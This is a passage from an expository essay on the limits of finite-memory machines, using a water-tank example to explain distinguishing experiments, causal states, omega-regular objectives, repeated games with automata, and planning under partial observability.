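We can use the same procedure to work out how long an experiment has to run. After k rounds of splitting, two states are in different groups exactly when some sequence of at most k readings separates them. The splitting starts with at least two groups unless all the outputs are the same. Every round that changes anything adds at least one more group, and there can't be more groups than states. In a machine with n states, the splitting therefore ends after at most n − 2 rounds. So if any experiment can tell two states apart, one with at most n − 2 readings can. If we count the output before the first reading, the experimenter sees at most n − 1 outputs, which is Moore's bound.

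In some machines, telling two states apart takes all of this time. An alarm that turns on permanently after 24 low hourly readings in a row has 25 states, one for each count from 0 to 24. Only a run of 23 more low readings distinguishes a count of 0 from a count of 1.

Moore's bound is useful only to somebody who knows how many states the machine might have. A tester can watch a supplier's sealed box through 999 low hours in a row without learning that it would sound an alarm after 1,000. Even if the supplier guarantees a maximum number of states, the bound limits only the length of each experiment, and the tester may still have to try an enormous number of sequences.

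An experiment can also erase the information it was meant to find. Suppose we don't know whether the three-state monitor is clear or warned. We can find out by giving it a low reading, because it will then report a failure only if it was warned. But a full reading puts the monitor in the clear state either way, and no later experiment can determine which state it started in.

In some machines, every experiment has this problem. One example is a box with a lamp and three hidden settings. A full reading lights the lamp only if the setting was 1, a low reading lights it only if the setting was 3, and after either reading the box resets to setting 2. Any two settings are distinguishable, but a full reading erases the difference between 2 and 3, and a low reading erases the difference between 1 and 2, so no single experiment is sure to identify the initial setting. According to Calude and colleagues,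 results like this led researchers to propose finite automata as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The final state is easier to find. Moore proved that if all n states are distinguishable from each other, an experimenter can identify the machine's final state with at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs.

### How many states fit in memory?

Each bit has two settings, so a machine has at most $2^b$ states if everything in it that can change, including its clock and its place in the program, amounts to b bits. The three-state monitor therefore needs two bits.

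After b + 1 hours, there are $2^{b+1}$ possible sequences of readings, which is more than the number of states. At least two sequences must therefore lead to the same state, and from then on the machine responds identically to both if the later readings are the same. For a machine with one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits), this happens within 342 days. If the readings stop changing, a machine with n states returns to an earlier state within n steps and then repeats the same cycle of states.

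These limits matter for an objective over all future times, because any fixed memory eventually runs out of new states. Over shorter periods, they can be irrelevant in practice. The number of states in a kilobyte has 2,467 digits, and a 64-bit counter of hours would take about two million billion years to overflow. For a tank that will last less than a century, it is reasonable to treat the counter as unlimited.

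### What prediction requires

A machine's table groups histories, and how useful that grouping is depends on what the machine is for. The three-state monitor keeps exactly the information needed to check objective 1, but forecasting the gauge requires different information.

*Prediction Processes* (Shalizi, 2016) defines two histories as predictively equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future events. If every reading is an independent draw, all histories are equivalent and form a single class. A process that repeats with period p has p classes, one for each point in the cycle.

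Under "always pump", the next reading is full with probability 0.9 whatever happened before, so forecasting needs only one state. Under "pump only when low", this probability is 0.7 after a full hour and 0.9 after a low one, so forecasting needs two states. Neither forecast depends on whether the tank has ever been low two hours running. The histories F L L F and F F F F are therefore equivalent for the forecaster, but not for the monitor. A machine that does both jobs under "pump only when low" needs four states: clear, warned, failed with the tank now full, and failed with the tank now low.

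James Crutchfield and Karl Young described this construction in 1989 and called the predictive classes *causal states*. These states and the probabilities of moving between them form an *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine). Shalizi reports that researchers have independently invented variations on the idea at least six times, starting with the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s.

The causal states can be updated one reading at a time, for much the same reason as in the Myhill–Nerode proof. If u and v are predictively equivalent, a full hour has the same probability after u as after v, and so does "a full hour, and then some event E". Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of E after a full hour, so that is also the same for both histories. A forecaster who keeps only the causal state therefore never needs the details she has discarded. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999),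 in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the ε-machine is the unique smallest model that predicts as well as possible.

The causal state is enough for choosing a strategy as well as for forecasting. Shalizi cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick which implies that, for any way of penalising mistakes, the best strategy needs only the information in the causal state. This applies here only if the penalties depend solely on the future. Under objective 1, an operator also cares whether the tank has already failed, which the causal state does not record.

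The word "causal" is also a little misleading. Shalizi points out that the construction concerns what to expect when watching a process, not what would happen if somebody intervened. Under "always pump", a passive observer needs only one state, because the full and low readings lead to the same forecast. But an agent considering whether to switch off the pump needs to distinguish the two readings, because a low tank can't refill without the pump. For systems like this, Shalizi groups joint histories of inputs and outputs by how the system would respond to each further input, which gives two states for the tank.

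### Two states, or infinitely many

A fixed number of recent readings isn't always enough to determine the causal state. *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) gives the example of the Even Process, which has two causal states. In a tank version, a working tank breaks down with probability 1/2 each hour. Each breakdown causes exactly two low hours, after which the tank works again but may break down immediately. If the number of low hours since the last full one is even, the next reading is equally likely to be full or low. If it is odd, the next reading is certain to be low. After 100 low readings, the forecast still depends on whether the low spell started 100 or 101 hours ago, so a window of 100 readings is too short, as is any other fixed window. A single bit that flips after each low hour is enough, provided it starts with the correct value.

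Other processes that look just as simple have infinitely many causal states. Travers and Crutchfield note that this can happen even if a finite automaton can recognise which sequences of readings are possible. For example, suppose the tank has a hidden valve, which is either sound or sticking:

- If the valve is sound, the reading is full. By the next hour, the valve has started to stick with probability 1/2.
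- If the valve is sticking, the reading is low with probability 1/2, and an automatic reset then makes the valve sound. Otherwise the reading is full and the valve keeps sticking.

The valve is always sound after a low hour, so the tank is never low two hours in a row. Every sequence without two consecutive low hours is possible, so the three-state monitor for objective 1 also recognises the set of possible sequences.

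Forecasting is harder. Let b be the probability that the valve is now sticking. A full reading has probability 1 − b/2, and the probability that the reading is full and the valve is sticking afterwards is 1/2. So after a full reading, the probability of sticking becomes

$$\frac{1/2}{1-b/2} = \frac{1}{2-b}.$$

Just after a low hour, b is 0. As full hours follow, it becomes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching k/(k + 1) after k full hours. The chance that the next reading is low is half of b, so it goes from 0 to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Each number of full hours since the last low one gives a different forecast, so each is a different causal state. The valve has only two conditions, but the forecaster can't see them. Shalizi explains that a model with hidden states can be smaller, but the observer then has to track a probability distribution over those states, and these distributions correspond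 to the causal states.

Exact prediction here requires infinitely many states, but a machine that can tolerate small errors can manage with 50. The chance of a low reading approaches 1/2 as the number of full hours since the last low one grows, so we can merge all the states where that number is 49 or more. The 50 remaining states fit in six bits, and the forecast for the next hour is never off by more than one percentage point. The errors don't build up, because a low hour restarts the count.

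### Automata that never stop reading

The yes-or-no questions so far were about finite histories. An automaton reading an endless history has no last state, so we need another rule for accepting a history. In the early 1960s, J. Richard Büchi proposed marking some of the states and accepting a history if the automaton visits at least one marked state infinitely often. For objective 1, we can keep the three-state monitor and mark the clear and warned states. If the tank is ever low two hours in a row, the monitor stays in the failed state forever and never visits a marked state again.

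Objective 2 requires that every low hour is eventually followed by a full hour, which is the same as requiring infinitely many full hours. A *Büchi automaton* for it has two states, "latest reading full" and "latest reading low", and only the "full" state is marked.

For objective 2, the equivalence of pasts is no longer enough to determine the automaton's states. If we attach the same endless continuation to any two finite histories, the objective holds for both or for neither, because it depends only on whether the continuation has infinitely many full hours. All finite histories are therefore in one class. But an automaton with a single state can't define the objective, because it accepts everything if that state is marked and nothing if it isn't.

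We need two states because the marks are on states. If we mark the moves between states instead, one state is enough, with a marked move for a full reading and an unmarked move for a low one. The second state therefore only records that a full hour has just occurred, so that the acceptance condition can use this fact. It stores nothing else about the past that could affect the verdict.

Objective 3 is that the tank is always full from some hour on. All finite histories are equivalent for this objective as well, since only the continuation matters. The same two-state table also works, but the automaton must now accept a history if the automaton enters the "low" state only finitely often while reading it, which is a *co-Büchi* condition. The classes of pasts therefore don't fully specify an objective, since two objectives that disagree about F L F L… can have the same single class and the same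 table of moves, and differ only in the acceptance condition.

A finer equivalence does distinguish the endless cases. It treats two finite stretches of readings as interchangeable if replacing one with the other, once or infinitely often, never changes the verdict. For objective 2, non-empty stretches fall into two classes, those that contain a full hour and those that don't. Replacing F with L once makes no difference, but replacing every F with L in a history that is always full turns success into failure. For objective 3, the class depends on whether the stretch contains a low hour.

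No finite sequence of readings determines whether either objective is met, so neither automaton ever computes an answer. A finite automaton can still define such an objective because its acceptance condition is a mathematical statement about the whole infinite run.

With a fixed table of moves, Büchi's condition is too weak for objective 3. Suppose an automaton of this kind accepts exactly the histories that are full from some hour on. It accepts the history that is always full, so it must visit a marked state after some number of full hours. If a low hour follows that visit and every later hour is full, the automaton must still accept, so it visits a marked state again after the low hour. Repeating this step forever, with a new low hour after each such visit, produces a history that the automaton accepts because it visits marked states infinitely often, even though the tank is low infinitely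 often.

There are two ways around this. One is to allow *nondeterministic* automata, which can have several moves for the same reading and accept a history if at least one run meets the condition. For objective 3, the automaton can switch at any time to a marked state that permits only full readings. If the tank is always full from some hour on, switching at that hour gives a successful run. Rabin and Scott had introduced nondeterminism for finite tapes and showed that it adds no power there, since a deterministic machine can track all the states the nondeterministic one might be in. Nondeterminism does add power under Büchi's condition on endless histories.

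The other way is to keep the table fixed and use a more flexible acceptance condition. A *Muller* condition lists sets of states and accepts a history if the set of states visited infinitely often is on the list. A *parity* condition numbers the states and accepts a history if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. For objective 3, we can number the "full" state 0 and the "low" state 1. In 1966, Robert McNaughton proved that deterministic Muller automata can define everything that nondeterministic Büchi automata can. Deterministic parity automata can too.

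An *omega-regular objective* is a yes-or-no objective that an automaton of any of these kinds can define. If two objectives are omega-regular, so are the objectives of meeting both, meeting at least one, and failing the first. Each omega-regular objective can be described by a finite table of moves and an acceptance condition, so there are only countably many of them among the uncountably many objectives on endless histories. Objectives 1, 2 and 3 are omega-regular, but the 1% limit in objective 4 and the running tally in objective 5 are not.

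## Which objectives can a finite machine not check?

Objective 5 requires that low hours so far never outnumber full hours. To check this, a machine has to track the surplus of full hours, which can grow without limit.

Suppose a machine with n states could check this objective. Take the n + 1 histories that consist of 0, 1, 2, …, n full hours. There are more histories than states, so two of them must lead to the same state (the *pigeonhole principle*). Say these two have i and j full hours, with i smaller than j, and add j low hours to the end of each. The longer history now has a surplus of zero and still meets the objective, while the shorter one has failed. But the machine is in the same state after both, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.

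In the terms of the previous section, for any two of these histories, some run of low hours separates them. The histories therefore belong to different classes, and no finite automaton has enough states. An acceptance condition on endless histories doesn't help. If a deterministic parity automaton is in the same state after i and j full hours, it accepts both histories or rejects both under every endless continuation, including j low hours followed by full hours forever.

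*Verifying Regular Properties* (Katoen, 2019) gives another example of this kind, a vending machine that must never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins. As with the tank, any failure shows up after finitely many steps, but no finite automaton can recognise all the finite histories that prove a failure.

### Counters with a ceiling

A programmer would use a counter anyway. Eight bits can hold a surplus from 0 to 255, and a ninth can record a failure. If the surplus is 255 and the tank is full again, the usual choice is to leave the counter at 255.

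This counter can raise a false alarm. After 300 full hours and then 256 low ones, the true surplus is 44, but the counter has fallen below zero because it stopped rising at 255. It raises an alarm exactly when objective 5 has failed or some stretch of consecutive hours has contained at least 256 more low hours than full ones. The objective it checks is therefore omega-regular and stricter than objective 5. A programmer who prefers missed failures to false alarms can make the counter stop permanently at 255 and report success from then on.

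The ceiling makes no detectable difference during the life of a real tank, but over endless time "always pump" meets objective 5 with probability 98.8% and the capped version with probability zero. Under "always pump", the surplus grows by 0.8 per hour on average, so the counter reaches 255 after about two weeks. From any given hour, the chance that the surplus ever falls by 256 is $(1/9)^{256}$, so the chance of a false alarm within a century is less than 1 in $10^{238}$. Over endless time, however, a false alarm or a real one is certain, because every policy has at least a 10% chance of a low reading each hour, so 256 low hours in a row will happen eventually.

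### Long-run shares

Objective 4 limits low hours to 1% in the long run. Like objectives 2 and 3, it doesn't depend on how a history begins, so all finite histories are equivalent. Counting classes of finite histories therefore can't prove that no finite machine can check it, and the proof has to use endless histories.

If any history meets an omega-regular objective, then some history that eventually repeats itself also meets it. A Büchi automaton that accepts a history visits some marked state at least twice, and repeating the readings between two of those visits forever gives another history that it accepts. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) applies this fact to a different objective.

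We can divide time into blocks of 100 hours. A block is good if only its last hour is low, and bad if its last two hours are low. A finite automaton can define the objective that every block is good or bad and that infinitely many are bad. Some histories meet both this objective and objective 4. For example, if blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are bad and all others are good, the bad blocks become so rare that the share of low hours approaches 1%. If objective 4 were omega-regular, meeting both objectives at once would be too, so some history that eventually repeats itself would also have to meet both. But in such a history the bad blocks come back at regular intervals, which keeps the long-run share above 1%. Objective 4 is therefore not omega-regular.

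A more lenient reading would only require the share to keep returning to the limit. *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs* (2021) has an argument that rules this out too. It is easiest to follow with a limit of one half:

1. Take n full hours followed by n + 1 low ones. Repeating this pattern forever fails the objective for every n, because the share of low hours settles above one half.
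2. A machine that reads the pattern over and over must return to an earlier state. There are infinitely many values of n and only finitely many states, so some state m has a loop of this kind for infinitely many values of n.
3. In a parity automaton, the largest number on each of these loops must be odd, because repeating the loop forever is a failure. If we string different loops together, the largest number that appears infinitely often is still odd, so the automaton rejects the result.
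4. But we can choose each new loop to start with enough full hours to cancel the whole deficit so far. The share then keeps returning to one half, and the automaton has rejected a history that meets the objective.

*Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves that a finite automaton can't define the set of histories whose long-run average exists. The objectives a finite automaton can define are called omega-regular, and each is a finite list of patterns, where a pattern is a beginning of one kind followed by endlessly many stretches of another kind. If two stretches allowed by the same pattern had different averages, we could alternate ever longer runs of them, and the overall average would never settle. So each pattern could allow only one long-run average, and the whole list could cover only finitely many. But infinitely many are possible, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

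A designer can replace objective 4 with a stricter one that a finite machine can define, such as "from some point on, at most 10 low hours in every block of 1,000". Tracking this takes about 12,000 states, which fit in 14 bits. But the history with ever rarer bad blocks fails the stricter objective, because it has more than 10 low hours in infinitely many blocks of 1,000.

### Telling the time

A machine without a clock has to use its own states to keep time. If the readings never change, a machine with n states repeats itself within n steps, as the previous section explained. To do something only at hour N, it must therefore not return to an earlier state before then, which takes more than N states. The tank controller in the first section needs that many states to save electricity by not pumping in its last hour, because it has to identify which hour is the last.

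A machine needs few bits to count seconds for a long time. 20 bits last about 12 days and 32 bits about 136 years, and each further bit doubles the time. But for any fixed number of bits, there is a latest moment that the machine can single out.

Regular schedules are easier. A controller needs only 168 states to test the pump every 168 hours forever. If its readings stay constant, any finite machine eventually acts on a regular schedule.

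This rules out "act at prime-numbered hours". If the machine has started to repeat a cycle of c hours and acts at a prime hour p, it also acts at p + c, p + 2c and so on, including p + pc. But p + pc is p × (c + 1), which isn't prime.

### Reading the hour from a clock

Suppose that a clock on the wall shows the number of the hour in binary, and the machine reads it one digit at a time. Minsky and Papert (1966), in *Unrecognizable Sets of Numbers*, studied which sets of numbers a finite machine can recognise in this way. The primes are still out of reach, though the proof is harder. (They warn readers not to confuse this result with the trivial one about strings of prime length, which is the case without a clock.)

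Their proof depends on whether the machine has a *dead state*, a state from which no further digits can lead to the answer yes.

Suppose first that a machine with N states has no dead state, so that whatever digits it has read, it can reach an accepting state in fewer than N more. Minsky and Papert show that the numbers it accepts must make up at least $2^{-2N}$ of all numbers up to any limit. But the share of numbers that are prime eventually falls below any fixed positive value. About 1 number in 14 is prime near a million, and about 1 in 21 near a billion. So a machine that accepts exactly the primes would need a dead state.

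Now suppose the machine has a dead state, which it reaches after, say, the digits 101. It then rejects every number that starts with 101 in binary, namely 5, 10 to 11, 20 to 23, 40 to 47 and so on. The end of each range is about a fifth higher than its start. For large numbers, raising a limit by a fifth also raises the number of primes below it by about a fifth, so some of these ranges must contain primes. The same reasoning applies to any other starting digits, so the machine can't have a dead state either.

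A finite machine can't recognise squares, cubes or any higher powers, for the same reason. It can recognise the powers of two in binary, where they are a 1 followed by zeros, and three states are enough to check that. It can't recognise the powers of three in binary, but it can act at exactly hours 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on if the clock displays numbers in base three. Without a clock, the machine can't follow the powers of two or the powers of three, because the gaps between successive hours keep growing.

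This matters little for a machine with a limited life. A 20-bit counter can count hours for about 120 years. With a few dozen more bits of working memory, the controller can test each hour's number by trying all possible divisors.

An outside clock only moves the required memory into the environment, and the clock needs another binary digit each time the hour count doubles. If the clock has only m settings, then it and a machine with n states together form a larger machine with at most n × m states, which still repeats itself under constant readings. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman uses the same reasoning to show that finite machines that play a game against each other forever must fall into a cycle.

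Only a clock that can grow forever avoids this limit, and reading it takes longer and longer. The controller also relies on the clock being right. If somebody resets it, the controller will act at the wrong hours and won't be able to detect the mistake from constant gauge readings. Likewise, the controller could check objective 5 by reading a panel that showed whether the surplus had ever fallen below zero, but the panel's counter would need unlimited memory.

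### Players who cannot count to the last round

A lack of memory can also change the behaviour an objective leads to. As the first section described, two players who meet for a known number of rounds will betray each other in every round. The argument starts from the last round, so it works only if the players can tell when they have reached it.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the case with these payoffs, where each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

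| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players defect in all 100 rounds, each gets 100 points. Suppose instead each player is a finite automaton with at least 2 but fewer than 100 states. One two-state automaton cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If both players use it, each gets 300 points.

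A player who switches to an automaton that first defects before the last round gains one point in that round and loses at least two in every later round. The only profitable change is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th, which gives 301 points. But the other player cooperates in every round until then, so the automaton would need 100 different states to change its behaviour at that moment. With fewer states, neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an *equilibrium*. Both players still want as many points as possible over the 100 rounds, and because their automata can't count that far, each gets three times as many as if both had always defected.

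Abraham Neyman's original theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), is more surprising, because it also covers automata that can count to the last round. As Neyman restates it, for any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of 3. For k = 2, the automata have between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^2$ states, and each player averages about 2.5 or more. The players may choose their automata at random in these equilibria. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to two-player games in general.

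Enough memory brings back the usual outcome. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) reports a theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that if both automata have at least $2^{T-1}$ states in a game of $T$ rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For 100 rounds, the required number of states has 30 digits, but it takes only 99 bits of memory, which any modern computer has. They also proved that in sufficiently long games, an average payoff above 2.9 is possible if just one player has fewer than $T/132$ bits of memory. One kilobyte is below this limit if the game lasts more than about 1.1 million rounds.

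*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) objects that the equilibria in these theorems use complicated strategies and large automata, so they don't satisfactorily explain why people cooperate. The theorems show that bounded players can cooperate, but not that real players come to cooperate this way. The two-state automaton above is simple enough, but it doesn't describe people either, because they can count to 100.

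### Differences that the sensors miss

More memory can't help a machine whose sensors can't distinguish success from failure. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) study this problem for robots in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*. They describe a robot's future as an endless *trace*, which lists its true state, action and observation at every step. A task is the set of traces in which the robot succeeds.

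A designer usually describes a task with only part of this information. Sakçak and colleagues compare three options:

- *States* describe where the robot really is at each step.
- *Action and observation histories* contain what the robot did and what its sensors reported.
- *Information states* are the sets of states the robot could be in, given its actions and observations so far.

A description can capture a task only if no successful trace looks the same as an unsuccessful one under that description. For example, suppose that a robot without sensors is somewhere in a corridor of ten cells and can move left or right. Its task is to visit the leftmost cell at some point. If it always moves right, it succeeds if it started in the leftmost cell and fails if it started in the next one. Its actions are the same in both cases, so no rule about actions and observations can define the task, even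 with unlimited memory. (The robot can still make sure that it succeeds, by moving left nine times.)

Other tasks are impossible to describe in terms of states:

| Task | States | Actions and observations | Information states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the leftmost cell without any sensor | yes | no | no |
| Receive at least one negative reading from a distance sensor that sometimes gets the sign wrong | no | yes | no |
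| Get a clear light reading that shows which of two symmetrical starting points the robot came from | no | yes | yes |
| Keep returning to a goal that the robot's sensor always detects | yes | yes | yes |

For tasks written as formulas in temporal logic, Sakçak and colleagues prove that these are the only possible combinations, apart from tasks that none of the three can express. Information states are calculated from actions and observations, so any task that can be expressed in information states can also be expressed in actions and observations. A task that can be expressed both in states and in actions and observations can also be expressed in information states.

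All five tank objectives pass this test because they are about gauge readings. An objective about litres might fail it, as in the first section's example of the engineer who opens the hatch to measure them.

The same formula can also mean different things depending on whether it refers to states or information states. In the corridor, "eventually in the leftmost cell" concerns the robot's true position if it refers to states. If it refers to information states, it only requires the leftmost cell to be one of the robot's possible positions. A single move to the left satisfies this, even if the robot started at the far right and is now in the ninth cell.

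## How well can a planner with finite memory pursue an objective?

No finite automaton can check objective 4, which limits low hours to 1% in the long run, but a planner may need no memory to meet it. Suppose the tank has a better pump, so that after an hour of pumping the reading is full with probability 0.995. "Always pump" then keeps the long-run share of low hours at 0.5% with probability 1.

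More generally, if a Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see the current state, then some fixed rule with one action per state achieves the best possible long-run average. With the original pump, the tank has four fixed rules. Two of them rest the pump when the tank is low, so the tank stays low forever after the first low reading. Of the other two, "always pump" is better. It leaves the tank low in 10% of hours, and no policy can achieve a smaller share, however much memory it uses.

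The reason is easiest to see when each action leads to a known next state. An endless path through finitely many states keeps returning to states it has already visited, so we can cut it into loops that pass through no state twice, with at most a few steps left over. The path's average is a weighted average of the loops' averages, so it can't exceed the best loop's average. An agent can follow the best loop forever without memory, because the loop leaves each state in only one way.

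If chance plays a part, we can describe the agent's behavior by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. These shares satisfy linear equations because, in the long run, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The average reward is also linear in the shares, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the flat-sided region of possible shares, where the agent uses only one action in each state it keeps visiting.

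A checker has a harder task than a planner because a checker doesn't choose the history. It has to judge every infinite history correctly, including those in which the share of low hours gradually falls towards 1%, which a planner can avoid.

### Playing against the environment

An engineer who needs a guarantee can treat the environment as an opponent, usually in a game on a graph. Each state belongs to one of two players, who chooses the next move from that state. Each move has a label, such as "full" or "low". The first player wins if the endless sequence of labels meets the objective. Otherwise, the second player wins.

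In 1969, J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved that finite memory is enough for omega-regular objectives. In modern terms, they showed that in every game on a finite graph with an omega-regular objective, one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does, and a finite automaton can carry it out. They also showed that an algorithm can determine the winner and construct the automaton.

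For example, suppose a pump can fill one of two tanks each hour, and the objective is to fill both infinitely often. A controller without memory faces the same situation every hour, so it always fills the same tank. With one bit of memory, it can alternate between the tanks and meet the objective.

The usual modern proof runs a deterministic parity automaton for the objective alongside the game. The winner then depends only on which of the numbers assigned to the automaton's states appear infinitely often, and the winning player can choose each move from the current position alone. This position includes the automaton's state, so the automaton also serves as the planner's memory. The same construction gives a finite-memory policy that maximizes the probability of meeting an omega-regular objective in a finite Markov decision process.

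The converse fails on finite graphs, since long-run averages need no memory there but aren't omega-regular. Patricia Bouyer, Mickael Randour and Pierre Vandenhove, in *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs*, prove that it holds if the graphs may be infinite. An objective is omega-regular exactly when two conditions hold:

- In every game with this objective, on a finite or infinite graph, one of the players has a winning strategy.
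- There is a single finite memory, updated only by the labels of the moves, with which both players can play optimally in all these games. To play optimally is to win from every state from which winning is possible.

Infinite graphs matter because they can offer infinitely many choices, each slightly better than the last. Suppose a controller can choose among infinitely many loops that start and end at the same junction. Loop n has n good blocks and one bad block. As in the previous section, a block lasts 100 hours, with one low hour if it is good and two if it is bad. The share of low hours is 1.5% in loop 1, 1.1% in loop 9 and 1.01% in loop 99. A controller with m memory states can choose at most m different loops, so its long-run share stays above 1% by some fixed amount and it fails objective 4. A controller that takes loops 1, 2, 3 and so on meets the objective, but it has to remember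 an ever larger loop number.

Letting the memory depend on the graph, instead of requiring one memory for all graphs, wouldn't change the theorem, because we can put infinitely many graphs side by side and treat them as one.

The theorem also requires that finite memory be enough for both players. Chatterjee and Fijalkow studied objectives such as "the gaps between full hours never grow beyond some limit", where the limit can be any number. The player pursuing this objective needs no memory, but the opponent needs unlimited memory to create longer and longer gaps, and the objective isn't omega-regular. However, to show that finite memory is enough for both players in all games, it suffices to examine games in which only one of them has choices.

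### Two rooms and two currencies

Some objectives need infinite memory even on a tiny graph. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (2010) proved this for objectives that set targets for several long-run averages at once. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) analyses an example with two rooms. Each step in the first room pays 2 dollars, each step in the second pays 2 euros, and moving between them takes one step and pays nothing. The aim is to average at least 1 dollar and 1 euro per step.

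An agent that stays k steps in each room before moving earns 2k dollars and 2k euros every 2k + 2 steps, so it averages

$$\frac{2k}{2k+2} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

in each currency. Staying 9 steps gives 0.9 and staying 99 steps gives 0.99.

No amount of finite memory lets an agent average 1 in both currencies. A finite-memory agent that doesn't use chance eventually repeats a cycle. If the cycle includes a move between rooms, the two averages add up to less than 2, so at least one is below 1. If it doesn't, the agent stays in one room forever and averages zero in the other currency.

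*Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (2015) describes a strategy in which an agent with unlimited memory stays for one step in each room, then two steps in each, then three, and so on. After M rounds, the agent has spent 2/(M + 3) of its time moving. This fraction approaches zero as M grows, so both averages approach 1.

The gain from unlimited memory is small. With n memory states, an agent that can see which room it is in can stay n − 1 steps in each room and average 1 − 1/n. With twenty bits of memory, its average is within one millionth of the target.

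The agent can also get an expected average of 1 in each currency by tossing a coin at the start and staying in the chosen room forever. But every history then has an average of 2 in one currency and 0 in the other, so the agent is certain to miss the target.

More finite memory doesn't always bring an agent closer to the best result. *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) gives an example that we can describe as a machine with two settings. One costs 9 dollars and 1 euro per step, and the other costs 1 dollar and 9 euros. For each currency, take the lowest value that the running average cost keeps returning to. The agent wants to minimize the larger of these two values.

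With any finite memory, both averages settle and add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. An agent with unlimited memory can score at most 2 by using the second setting until the dollar average falls to 2, then the first until the euro average falls to 2, and so on forever. It does better because the scoring rule is lenient and uses each currency's average at the times when that average is best. In the two rooms, the same leniency would let both averages keep returning to values as close to 2 as one likes, if the agent makes each stay long enough to outweigh everything before it.

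An agent that must pay a fixed amount of each currency every step can't use such strategies. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* shows that some finite-memory strategy keeps every average at or above this amount exactly when the agent can pay forever from a large enough starting reserve. If the agent in the two rooms must pay 0.9 of each currency per step, starts in the dollar room and stays 9 steps at a time, a reserve of 9 euros is enough. If it must pay 1, no reserve lasts forever, because every move lowers its combined holdings by 2, and if it stops moving, it runs out of the other currency. An agent that makes ever longer stays therefore eventually runs out of money, even though its averages are high enough.

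### When the agent can't see the state

All the results so far assume that the agent can see the current state. If it can't, the best general approach is to track a probability distribution over the possible states. This can require infinitely many distributions, as with the sticking valve.

In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a finite Markov decision process with hidden states has a policy that reaches a given goal with a probability above a given threshold. The same is true when the objective is a long-run average reward above a threshold.

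The proof builds on an earlier result about automata with random moves. Even if the agent observes nothing, each sequence of actions changes the probabilities of the hidden states, and these probabilities can encode numbers with arbitrarily many digits. The proof uses this encoding to construct a planning problem that has a good plan exactly when a given computer program eventually stops. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a good plan exists.

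Planning becomes decidable if the plan must work in the worst case, not merely with high probability. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* (Rintanen, 2012) studies two such goals: keeping the world in acceptable states forever, and being able to reach a goal state again and again. If n yes-or-no variables describe the world, both problems take exponential time in n when the agent sees everything, and doubly exponential time when some variables are hidden. These are the same complexity classes as for reaching a goal once.

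| Goal | Full observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in acceptable states forever | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Keep reaching a goal state | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Exceed a given probability of reaching a goal | decidable | undecidable |

Worst-case goals are easier because a planner only needs to track which states are possible, not how likely they are. Ten yes-or-no variables describe 1,024 states, which gives $2^{1024}$ sets of possible states, a huge but finite number. The method also covers limits such as "at most 10 low hours in any 1,000 hours in a row", because a planner can include the last 1,000 readings in the state.

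If the agent sees everything, a short algorithm can determine how to stay in acceptable states. It starts with all acceptable states, removes those in which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state, and repeats until nothing changes. For objective 1 with the original pump, the monitor's acceptable states are "clear" and "warned". The algorithm first removes "warned", because the tank may stay low even if the pump runs. It then removes "clear", because any action may lead to "warned". No states remain, so no plan can guarantee objective 1.

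For goals that the agent must keep reaching, the set of possible states isn't always enough to choose an action. One of Rintanen's examples amounts to a game with a ball under one of three cups in a row. The agent never sees the ball. At each step it swaps the middle cup with the left or the right one, and it must get the ball into the middle infinitely often. The set of possible positions always contains all three, so a fixed rule based only on this set makes the same swap every time. If that is the left swap and the ball starts on the right, the ball never moves. An agent that alternates the two swaps succeeds, but it needs one bit of memory to track which comes next. Rintanen's algorithm therefore also records how many steps each possible state is from its next visit to the goal.

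An agent can sometimes use randomness in place of memory. If the agent in the cup game tosses a coin before each swap, the ball visits the middle infinitely often with probability 1. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a similar example, in which two states look identical but require different actions to reach a goal. Without memory, an agent that follows a fixed rule never reaches the goal, but one that chooses at random reaches it with probability 1. However, an agent that acts at random may take much longer than one with memory, and it isn't guaranteed to succeed by any particular step.

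### Controllers of a fixed size

A practical planner can limit itself in advance to *finite-state controllers*. Such a controller has a fixed number of memory states, each with its own action or action probabilities, and each observation moves it to another memory state. The controller and a finite environment together form a finite Markov chain, so an engineer can calculate exactly how well the controller performs.

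This is consistent with the undecidability result. The engineer can evaluate any controller, but she may not know how much better a larger one would do, and no general method can determine whether any policy exceeds a given threshold.

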